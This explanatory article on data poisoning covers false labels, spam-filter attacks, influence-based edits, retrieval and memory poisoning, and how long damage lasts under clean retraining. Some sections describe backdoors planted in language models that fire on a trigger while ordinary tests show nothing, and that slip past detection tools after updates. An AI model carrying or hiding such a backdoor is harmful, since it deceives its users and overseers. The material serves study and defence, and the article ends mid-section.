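# Data poisoning and false feedback records: whether the damage to a learned model lasts and whether it corrects itself

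## What is data poisoning, and how do false records reach a model?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering records that a machine-learning model learns from. A record is a single item of training data, such as a document, a labelled example, a star rating, a vote or a logged reward. An attacker who tampers with records can change a model's behaviour without touching its code. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known cases were attacks on security software, one in 2006 on programs that generate signatures for recognising computer worms and one in 2008 on spam filters.

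A poisoned record is one that an attacker has inserted or altered. All other records count as honest, even if they contain accidental errors. Researchers often measure the scale of poisoning by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned records, or the poison fraction, which is their share of all records. The same count can correspond to very different fractions. For example, 250 poisoned documents make up a quarter of a collection of 1,000 documents, but only one in four million of a collection of a billion.

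### How a model learns from records

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple spam filter has one parameter, a weight, for each word it knows. To judge a message, it adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the message is spam. Each training record pairs a message with a label *y*, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The loss measures how far *p* is from *y*. It is usually −log *p* for spam and −log(1 − *p*) for legitimate mail, so it is large for a confident mistake and almost zero for a confident correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all the records.

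Training adjusts the parameters in gradient steps. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and a step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In the spam filter, one record shifts the weight of each word in its message by *η*(*y* − *p*), where *y* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability of spam. If the filter gives a real piece of spam a probability of 0.9, a correct label of 1 raises the weights by 0.1*η*, while a false label of 0 lowers them by 0.9*η*, nine times as far. The steps work the same way in a large language model, which has billions of parameters and whose main loss measures how badly it predicted the next word of a text. The procedure treats every record as evidence and has no independent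 check on which records are true.

How long a poisoned record affects a model depends partly on when these steps happen. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page for developers, distinguishes static training, in which a developer trains a model once and keeps serving it, from dynamic training, which continues as new data arrive. Static training is simpler, but the model goes stale. Keeping it current through dynamic training takes more resources and closer monitoring.

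Dynamic training takes two forms, and poisoned records affect them differently. In periodic retraining, an operator discards the old parameters and fits new ones to a refreshed collection, such as the last ninety days of mail. A poisoned record loses all direct influence once it drops out of that window. In continual updating, the operator keeps the parameters and adjusts them with each new batch. Even if the poisoned record is never used again, its effect on the parameters remains until later updates undo it. Language model training combines elements of both. A developer pretrains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it gathered from the web by automatic programs called crawlers, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set. A later model trained from scratch may still learn from the same poisoned page if the page remains in the collection.

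### What attackers want and what they can do

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, which NIST classes as an attack on availability. Others want only one particular mistake, such as a filter that lets through mail from a single sender. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned records and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST observes that backdoors are unusual in requiring control over both the training data and the later input, since somebody has to supply the trigger. However, an innocent user can supply it unknowingly. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes an experiment by researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic in which the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the course of ordinary work.

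What attackers can do varies just as much. Some can insert new records, alter existing ones, or flip labels while leaving the content alone. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls a record's content but someone else labels it. A still weaker attacker can only give feedback, by reporting, rating or voting on what a system has already produced. This creates a feedback record and requires no special access. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that in 2017 users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in two app stores.

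The poisoned share of a dataset also depends on timing. If a system gathers 10,000 honest records a day and keeps everything, a single burst of 1,000 poisoned records makes up 9 per cent of the collection after one day and 0.1 per cent after a hundred days. An attacker who sends 1,000 every day keeps the share at 9 per cent for as long as the attack continues. Two documented campaigns, one against a mail filter and one against crawled text, roughly follow these two patterns.

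### Spam reports against Gmail's filter

Gmail users who find a legitimate message in the spam folder can mark it as not spam, and these reports become part of the classifier's training data. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. In terms of the small filter above, each report labelled a message 0 when it should have been 1. Bursztein calls the technique model skewing because it aims to move the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it rejects. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, so the false reports came in repeated bursts.

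Bursztein does not say whether any of the four campaigns changed the filter's behaviour, by how much, or for how long. One reason to doubt a large effect is that Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one component would not alone have decided what reached an inbox. Bursztein also gives developers general advice to cap how many examples any one user can contribute and to compare each newly trained classifier with its predecessor before launch, but he reports no test of these measures against the four campaigns. The campaigns do show that organised attackers thought this method worth trying repeatedly and at scale.

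### Poison Fountain and crawled training text

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, targets the text that web crawlers collect. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that its members, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project asks website owners to expose crawlers to a feed of faulty material, which it advertises as "practically endless". It aims to degrade models generally by supplying this material continuously. At launch, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter the material out.

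Ten months later, in August 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed for *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two thirds contained an invented fact, a misused or non-existent programming function, or broken logic. The text read fluently and nearly all the code was syntactically valid.

Next, a crawler has to collect the records. AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch, so the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training collections draw from. Its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 held 14 captures of the feed, all from the developer's address. They held none from the one independent deployment that the researchers could identify.

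Before training, developers usually filter crawled material to remove duplicates, foreign-language pages and text that appears to be of low quality. Zhang and colleagues ran the Poison Fountain output through four public filters of this kind, none of which tested whether a statement was true. The filter for code, StarCoder2, kept 93.6 per cent of it, against 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub, and the code it kept was about as defective as the code that went in. That filter is used on public code repositories, not web pages, so the figure matters only for poisoned code that someone uploads to a repository. The filters for text kept between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent. A rule about how many words contain letters caused most of the removals, and it removed real technical documentation at a higher rate.

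The researchers documented small-scale uptake of this material but trained no model on it, and no one has yet shown that Poison Fountain affects any model. The fourteen captures they documented are far fewer than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in an experiment they cite. Even that comparison is generous to Poison Fountain. A backdoor attack repeats one association between a trigger and a response, so its gradient steps add up, whereas the errors in Poison Fountain's feed differ from one document to the next, so many of their gradient steps should cancel or scatter.

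Other attempts to get text into training collections also show that putting text on the web does not guarantee an effect on a model. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies disinformation, counted roughly 40,000 English-language pages of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year before. It could not test whether a model had absorbed them, because the large open model it used had been trained on data only up to December 2023. In tests on older material, the model completed an article from the Russian broadcaster RT, archived at least 17 times, almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Even a successful completion shows only that the model memorised the wording, not that its answers to ordinary questions changed.

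Attackers can use public comment sections to place text on pages they do not own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how often such comments would reach the training data. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9 per cent survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Together, these figures give an inclusion rate of about 0.13 per cent. That is low for any one comment, but attackers can post many comments cheaply by automating the process.

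### False entries that a model reads when it answers

Some incidents called data poisoning involve no training. Many assistants look up text when answering, either in a search index or in stored notes from earlier conversations, and the software adds what it finds to the model's input. A false entry in either source can change the answer without changing the model's parameters.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a web page ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Everything on the page was invented, including the championship it cited. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the ranking. Although the title refers to training data, the speed suggests that the chatbots fetched the page when answering, since developers do not normally gather new data, train a model on it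 and release that model within a day. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Memory poisoning is the equivalent attack on an assistant's stored notes. Prompt injection, a better-known attack, inserts hostile instructions into a conversation, and its effect typically ends with that conversation. After memory poisoning, the assistant may recall a false fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with, according to David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, cited in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

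Even when a false entry has persisted for weeks, the model itself has not changed. The operator can therefore end the direct effect by deleting the entry or, as DFRLab notes for search results, by blocking the offending site when the system answers. Indirect effects can outlive the entry. The assistant may have written further notes based on the false one, or its answer may have been posted on a web page that a crawler later collects, at which point the answer becomes a training record.

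### What becomes of the damage

Damage inside the parameters offers no entry to delete. Its course depends on which records the model learns from next.

The damage may be washed out, shrinking towards zero as honest records arrive, without intervention. Graf and colleagues observed this in part. They pretrained small language models on text that included a small amount of poison favouring one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the induced preference, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. But clean data do not always help. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that all contained the same trigger feature, with little effect. When they added clean examples without the trigger,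 the models learned from the contrast to link the bad behaviour to the trigger, which created a backdoor. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from about 7 to 16 per cent.

Damage is locked in when it lasts because the learner no longer collects the records that would correct it. In a mail filter, whether damage gets locked in depends largely on the direction of the error. False reports of "not spam" let junk into inboxes, where users see it and report it, and those reports help correct the filter. False reports of "spam" against an honest sender move that sender's mail into a folder that few people open. Hardly anyone then sees the mistake to report it, so the filter can stay wrong.

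A learned behaviour is dormant when it no longer shows in tests but can easily be revived, for instance by a little further training. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to whether a backdoor is dormant, because they can miss one that is fully active. In the experiment that 凤凰网 reported, the researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and then put the models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had 32 tries at each prompt that contained the trigger, and it produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of those prompts. The recorded rate on ordinary requests was 0.0 per cent.

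## How can a few false records change what a model learns?

Fitting a straight line is about the simplest kind of learning, and one false record can change the sign of the line's slope. Take a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, whose only parameter is the slope *w*. Least squares, the standard fitting method, minimizes the sum of squared errors, which gives *w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*², with both sums taken over all the records. Ten honest records at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 give a slope of 10/10 = 1. If an attacker adds one record at *x* = 10, *y* = −10, the slope becomes (10 − 100)/(10 + 100) = −90/110, or about −0.82.

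The false record has a large effect because its input is far from the others. The formula squares the inputs, so one record at *x* = 10, *y* = −10 has the same effect as a hundred records at *x* = 1, *y* = −1. Statisticians call this pull leverage. In this example a record's leverage is *x*² / Σ*x*², which is how far the line moves at that point when the record's own output moves by one unit. The attacker's record has a leverage of 100/110, about 0.91, so the line passes close to it, which makes the record harder to detect. The line misses the false record and each of the ten honest records by the same amount, 1.82, so an analyst can't identify the false one by looking for the worst fit.

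Suppose the software accepts only inputs and outputs between −1 and 1. The worst record an attacker can add is then *x* = 1, *y* = −1, which lowers the slope only to 9/11, about 0.82. Both limits are needed. If only inputs were limited, a record at *x* = 1, *y* = −100 would drag the slope to about −8.2. With both limits and a majority of honest records, the worst possible slope is 1 minus twice the poison fraction, so an attacker has to supply a lot of the data to do a lot of damage. Without the limits, it would take a thousand honest records instead of ten to bring the slope back up to 0.82. Range limits are cruder than medians or trimming and distort honest records that happen to be extreme, but they prevent a single false record from dominating the fit.

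### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

For the line, an attacker can find the worst record with a little algebra, but most models require a search, which researchers write as a two-level optimisation problem. On the inner level, the developer trains as usual, producing the parameters *θ̂*(*P*) that minimise the total loss over the honest records and the poisoned records *P*. On the outer level, the attacker chooses *P*, within some limit on the number and content of the records, to maximise a score *A*(*θ̂*(*P*)). The score is the model's loss on ordinary test data if the attacker wants it to do badly at everything, or the probability of the wrong answer to a particular input if the attacker wants a particular mistake. The search is difficult because evaluating each candidate *P* means training a model with those records included.

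Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to construct a damaging false record for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Small changes to one training record usually shift the boundary between the classes smoothly. Biggio and colleagues could therefore calculate which small change to a false record would raise the error, make that change, update the boundary and repeat.

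Biggio and colleagues tried this on 100 training images of handwritten digits, in pairs such as 7 against 1. The false record started as a copy of an honest image with its label flipped. In the runs they show, adding that copy to the training set gave an error rate of 2–5 per cent, which rose to 15–20 per cent once they had optimised its pixels. The label was false in both cases, so most of the damage came from optimising the pixels. The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data, and each image has a large influence in a set of only 100. They still had to cap how far the false record could stray, because with a straight boundary, as with the line, the loss it could cause had no upper limit.

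An attacker can also look for the fewest changes that produce a chosen result. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, did this for preference tuning, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. In the simplified model they analysed, flipping one judgement shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current parameters. The attacker therefore does not need to retrain the model to test each set of flips, and only has to find flips whose shifts add up to the total needed to produce the target model. However, even deciding whether such a set exists is computationally hard in general.

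Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of flips needed. Their model has bounded inputs, so each flip has a limited effect, and the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from the target. That pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so a larger clean dataset will generally require more flips.

### Estimating the effect of one record

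The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates a record's effect without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. Adding a record *z* to *n* others shifts the parameters by approximately −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the new record's loss changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, *H*, measures how steeply the average loss on the existing records curves upwards around the current parameters. A record has most influence when its gradient is large in a direction where this curvature is small, because the parameters can then move further without greatly increasing the loss on the other records.

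In the line example, the estimate is accurate for the nearby record and badly wrong for the distant one. With half the squared error as the loss, *H* is 1 before the attack. The record at *x* = 1, *y* = −1 has a gradient of 2, so the formula predicts a slope of 0.80, close to the true 0.82. The record at *x* = 10, *y* = −10 has a gradient of 200, so the formula predicts a slope of −19, but the true slope is −0.82. The formula keeps the resistance at its old value, while the distant record adds enough curvature to raise the total elevenfold. The estimate is meant for small changes, and its error is largest for the records with the most leverage.

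*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates with the actual effect of leaving a record out and retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple classifier much like the small spam filter described earlier, but poorly for neural networks. A neural network can settle into many different solutions, so retraining may produce a different one for reasons unrelated to the missing record. Developers also tend to stop training early, in which case part of the measured change comes from training for longer.

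Bae and colleagues found that the estimates instead accurately measured how the model would change if the record were removed while the model's predictions were kept close to the current ones. They consider this good enough for finding mislabelled records and even for designing poisoned data. The estimates are less useful to an attacker whose victim will train a new model from scratch.

Retraining can also give inconsistent measurements of a record's influence. According to Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, the same record can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Influence scores may also miss redundancy among similar records, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out. If 250 documents all teach the same backdoor, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may look harmless. *Delta-Influence* reports that leading influence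 methods often fail to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned records behind it, and redundancy could be one reason.

In language models, influence scores are informative but unreliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the text that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The records with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, either deleted the fine-tuning examples with the most extreme scores or counted them twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction to the prediction.

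### Mislabelled, misleading and triggered records

The simplest poisoned record is a genuine example with a false label. It is also the easiest to catch, since anyone who reads it carefully can see the mistake, but its effect on the model may be much harder to see. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that predict a value for one row of a table from other, labelled rows in their input. The models aren't trained on these rows, but the experiment isolates the effect of the label. Adding one copy of the target row with a wrong label flipped most of the predictions that had been correct, while adding the same copy with the true label flipped almost none. Predictions for other rows hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably notice nothing.

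Poisoned records can carry correct labels, so checking labels does not always catch them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, with training emails that were correctly labelled as spam but also contained huge numbers of ordinary words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier experiment that suggested this would work. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam, and in two tests the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent and from 94 to 84 per cent.

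SpamBayes scores a word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* the share of legitimate ones, the basic score is *s* / (*s* + *h*). A word that occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score rises to about 0.68, and the word counts as a sign of spam. The same emails can raise the scores of tens of thousands of words at once.

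Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They used a list of 90,000 words taken from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Attack emails amounting to 1 per cent of the training set made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The 1 per cent figure is a little misleading because it measures messages rather than words. SpamBayes limits each message's effect on any one word by counting the word only once, but it had no limit on how many different words a message could contain. When the attack emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset, or roughly 86 per cent of all the words in the training set.

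A narrower version of the attack aimed to block a single future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues tested it on only 20 target emails. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed just 30 per cent of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. The researchers also tested a defence that measured each message's effect on accuracy before adding it to the training set. The defence caught every broad attack email in a small trial, but it could not tell the narrow ones from ordinary spam because the email they would harm had not arrived yet.

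Koh and Liang made misleading records that looked normal, unlike a message stuffed with dictionary words, which a reader might find suspicious. They used an image network that told dogs from fish and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the network classified correctly, they searched for an invisible change to a training image that would flip the network's answer. They left all the labels unchanged. Altering one training image flipped the answer for 57 per cent of the test images, altering two did so for 77 per cent, and altering ten for all but one.

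Leverage helps explain how such small changes could matter. In pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the features that the last layer received, they moved by an amount comparable to that whole distance. Limiting pixel values would therefore not have bounded that layer's inputs. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

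Even the finished model can look fine when it has a backdoor. Honest records rarely contain the trigger, so hardly anything in the data contradicts what the poisoned records teach about it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is also unlikely to try it, whereas a targeted attack on one dog photograph produces an error on an ordinary photograph that somebody might test.

This ordering has exceptions. A crude backdoor may repeat one odd string across hundreds of records, and that string is easier to search for than a few altered pixels. But attackers can disguise backdoor records too. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, mention a backdoor variant from 2019 whose trigger is invisible in the training data. Graf and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which harmless-looking pretraining text produced malicious behaviour.

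### Why random errors do less harm

Honest records contain mistakes too, but mistakes in different directions tend to offset each other. Suppose 1,000 records have *x* = 1, and 900 of them have the correct output of 1 while the other 100 are wrong by 1, up or down at random. The fitted slope will typically be off by about 0.01. If an attacker makes all 100 err downwards, the slope will be off by 0.1. In general, *k* errors of equal size add up to about √*k* times one error if their directions are random, and to *k* times one error if they all go in the same direction.

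Random mistakes only partly cancel out. In a classifier, random mislabelling of both classes may leave the boundary roughly in place but still make the model less certain. Honest mistakes that all err in the same direction do not cancel out at all.

How much more damage an attacker can do than random errors would depends on what the attacker knows. Mukhoty, Dey and Kar (2022), in *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models*, distinguish three levels. An oblivious attacker chooses which records to corrupt and what false labels to give them without seeing the data, which amounts to adding noise. A partially adaptive attacker also chooses the records without seeing the data, but sees the data and the true model before choosing the labels. A fully adaptive attacker knows the data and the true model when making both choices. Testing a defence only with randomly scrambled labels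 therefore covers only the weakest of these attackers.

### Editing existing documents by influence

Rosser and colleagues extended Koh and Liang's image attack to larger training sets and to language models. Their method uses influence estimates to choose existing training items and compute small edits that should produce a particular behaviour, even if none of the edited items shows it. The attacker needs full access to a similar model and a representative sample of its training data.

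In the main image experiment, researchers edited 100 of 45,000 training images, or 0.2 per cent, and repeated the last of the model's ten training passes through the data. They did this 2,000 times, pairing each of 200 test images with each of ten classes as the target. The target's probability rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of cases in which the model chose the target rose from 10 to 37 per cent. The share started at 10 per cent because one of the ten targets for each image was always the class the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 cases, the attack changed the model's prediction to the target 547 times, or about 30 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Inserting 100 mislabelled copies of the test image generally worked better than the subtle edits, but anyone inspecting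 the data could have spotted the copies.

The effect shrank when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, and it carried over only weakly to a network with a different design. It was far smaller in a language model. They trained a model with 8 million parameters on 2.12 million short stories, changed about a tenth of the text in each of 100 stories, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. They wanted the model to prefer one animal's name to another, such as "cat" where it would have predicted "bee". The target word usually became more likely, but it overtook the original word in only about 0.1 per cent of positions. They concluded that "there is not good evidence" that current attacks of this kind survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

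Blunter edits do work on larger language models. Luo and colleagues took the examples for which deletion and double counting had worked so poorly, kept the questions, and rewrote the answers to either encourage or discourage the model from declining unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the behaviour moved in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. Influence scores can apparently find records worth changing even when they are poor at predicting the effect of reweighting. But Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, more than ten times the share in the image experiment, and the new answers openly displayed the desired behaviour. An attacker who copied this method would have a stronger effect but lose the concealment that made the subtle edits attractive.

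## When do honest records wash out the damage?

Suppose a film has *n* honest ratings that average 4 stars, and an attacker adds 50 false one-star ratings. Each false rating is 3 stars too low, so the error in the site's average is −3 × 50/(*n* + 50). With 50 honest ratings the error is −1.5 stars, with 950 it is −0.15, and with 9,950 it is −0.015. The error shrinks as honest ratings accumulate, even if nobody finds or deletes the false ones.

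This only works if honest ratings keep arriving whatever the score is. A site that stopped showing the film once its score fell would collect few new ratings for it, and the error could last.

### How fast a learner forgets

A site can compute its average without storing every rating. It keeps the current estimate *a* and, when the *m*th rating *r* arrives, updates it with *a* ← *a* + (*r* − *a*)/*m*. The weight 1/*m* shrinks over time, which gives old and new ratings the same influence. If the site wants its estimate to follow changes in quality, it can use a constant weight instead, such as *a* ← *a* + 0.01(*r* − *a*). Each honest rating then reduces the error by 1 per cent on average, so the error halves about every 69 honest ratings (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

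The table compares the two methods after the 50 false ratings. For simplicity, every honest rating is exactly 4, and the constant-weight estimate starts at 4.

| Honest ratings | Running average | Constant weight, attack came first | Constant weight, attack came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.5 | −0.72 | −1.19 |
| 950 | −0.15 | −0.0001 | −1.19 |
| 9,950 | −0.015 | effectively 0 | −1.19 |

The effect of an old attack fades much faster with the constant weight, but a new attack takes far fewer false ratings. An attacker needs 524 false ratings to lower a running average of 9,950 honest ones by 0.15 stars. With a constant weight of 0.01, six false ratings in a row are enough, however many honest ratings came before.

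Neither method helps if false ratings remain a fixed share of all ratings. If that share is 5 per cent, both estimates settle around 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85, a lasting error of −0.15, and more data only increases confidence in the wrong number. The damage fades if the number of false ratings is fixed, because their share then falls towards zero as honest ratings accumulate. It also fades if an attacker keeps adding false ratings but at an ever slower rate relative to honest users, since the share still falls towards zero.

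A more sophisticated formula than the average can't always remove the error either. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, give an example that can be adapted to ratings. Suppose 90 per cent of a film's ratings are three stars, 5 per cent are one star and 5 per cent are five stars. If the one-star ratings are fake, the true mean is about 3.11. If the five-star ratings are fake, it is about 2.89. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them, however many ratings there are.

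### Clean training and the distance bound

Much the same reasoning applies to some models with many parameters. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, asked how long a backdoor survives when a model's owner keeps fine-tuning the model on fresh, clean data. Earlier research had mostly treated trained models as fixed, which meant that a planted backdoor would remain.

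They first worked out how far poison can move a model. Let *α* be the poison fraction, *L*ₚ the loss on poisoned records and *L*₀ the loss on clean ones. Training on the mixture minimises *αL*ₚ + (1 − *α*)*L*₀ and gives parameters *θ*ₘᵢₓ, whereas clean data alone would have given *θ*₀. Li and colleagues proved that

‖*θ*ₘᵢₓ − *θ*₀‖ ≤ *α*‖∇*L*ₚ(*θ*₀)‖ / (*ασ*ₚ + (1 − *α*)*σ*₀).

The numerator measures how strongly the poisoned records pull on the clean model, and the denominator measures how strongly the combined loss resists. *σ*ₚ and *σ*₀ are the minimum upward curvatures of the two losses. For the film, with half the squared error as the loss, both curvatures are 1 and the false ratings pull with a gradient of 4 − 1 = 3. The bound is then 3*α*, or 0.15 at 5 per cent, which equals the error found above.

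According to their main theorem, if the owner fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data from the original source, with a learning rate of 1/(*σ*₀*t*) at step *t*, the model gets within any chosen distance *ε* of the clean one. The number of steps this takes grows with the poison fraction and is inversely proportional to *ε*.

That step count is probably too low for noisy data. Even an average of honest ratings has a random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Halving that error therefore takes four times as many ratings, while the theorem implies that twice as many would be enough. The conclusion that clean training eventually removes the damage doesn't depend on the exact rate.

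The learning rate starts high and then falls, so the first clean records have a large effect. In the film example, the first step has a weight of 1, so the first honest rating completely replaces the poisoned average.

### Why the proof needs a single minimum

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and the gradient gets larger the further the model is from it. Training therefore ends at the same point wherever it starts, so if the poison has only changed the starting point, its effect must disappear.

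Without that curvature, the loss can be flat in some directions around its minimum, and damage in those directions can last indefinitely. For example, poisoned records might give a made-up word a large negative weight in the small spam filter with one weight per word, so that any message containing it looks legitimate. Honest messages that don't contain the word never change its weight, however many there are, because the filter fits them equally well whatever that weight is. This is a simple backdoor, and it survives clean training even in a model far simpler than a neural network.

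Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, reduces even weights that the data leaves untouched, but it can do so very slowly. At the default settings in Li and colleagues' experiments, weight decay alone would take roughly 14,000 steps to halve such a weight.

A neural network's loss has many low points, so clean training may move a poisoned network to a nearby one where the backdoor still works. But the parameters that respond to a trigger usually also help to process ordinary inputs, so clean updates may damage the backdoor. We can't tell from the theorem which effect is stronger.

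### Fifteen updates on small image models

Li and colleagues tested this on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained a network on half of the training images, then updated it 15 times with new images. To imitate data that changes over time, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees before each update and gradually shifted the colours of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99 to 46 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 74 per cent on the photographs, so a model's owner would have had good reason to keep training it.

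The attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the records once, either in the original training or in the first update. The trigger was a small patch, a faint pattern blended into the whole image, or a slight warping of the image. Backdoors planted in the original training initially had an attack success rate of at least 99 per cent.

Li and colleagues defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50 per cent and counted at most 14 updates. This test is fairly lenient on the defender, because a backdoor that still works 40 per cent of the time counts as gone, and damage done while the attack is running doesn't count.

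All three backdoors weakened on both collections as the model received clean updates. Backdoors planted during the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in the first update, perhaps because full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer, so an attacker had to accept a greater risk of detection to make one last. The network forgot backdoors faster when the data changed more between updates, because it had more new material to learn.

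One result contradicted the theorem, which predicts that more poison takes longer to remove. Survivability rose with the poison fraction at first, but above a certain fraction it fell, eventually to zero. Li and colleagues did not explain why. The result is a reason not to apply the strongly convex theory too literally to neural networks.

The learning rate had the largest effect of the training settings Li and colleagues tried. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero, but also cut accuracy after 15 updates from 99 to 91 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 60 per cent on the photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it again within each update kept accuracy at 99 per cent on the digits and 91 per cent on the photographs, and in most cases the backdoor fell below the threshold after a single clean update. Training for 20 passes per update instead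 of 5 helped much less. They suspected that the networks were stuck in local minima, low points that small steps can't leave.

When the attacker poisoned two or five updates in a row, the backdoor generally lasted longer after the poisoning stopped, although not for every attack and collection. The backdoor stayed intact if the attacker poisoned enough of every update, much as a steady 5 per cent of false ratings keeps an average wrong.

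Partial forgetting can also make a backdoor harder to find. Li and colleagues tested two detection tools, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which search for a small change to the input that reliably switches the model's answer. Both tools flagged all three kinds of backdoor in the original models. After one clean update, they missed the backdoor in five of the six combinations of tool and attack. A low attack success rate also can't show whether a backdoor is gone or dormant, a distinction that matters a great deal for language models.

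### Regret and the corruption budget

In online learning, a learner makes a decision, receives feedback and updates in repeated rounds. An error at one moment doesn't show how much harm the learner does over its lifetime, so researchers measure this with regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight.

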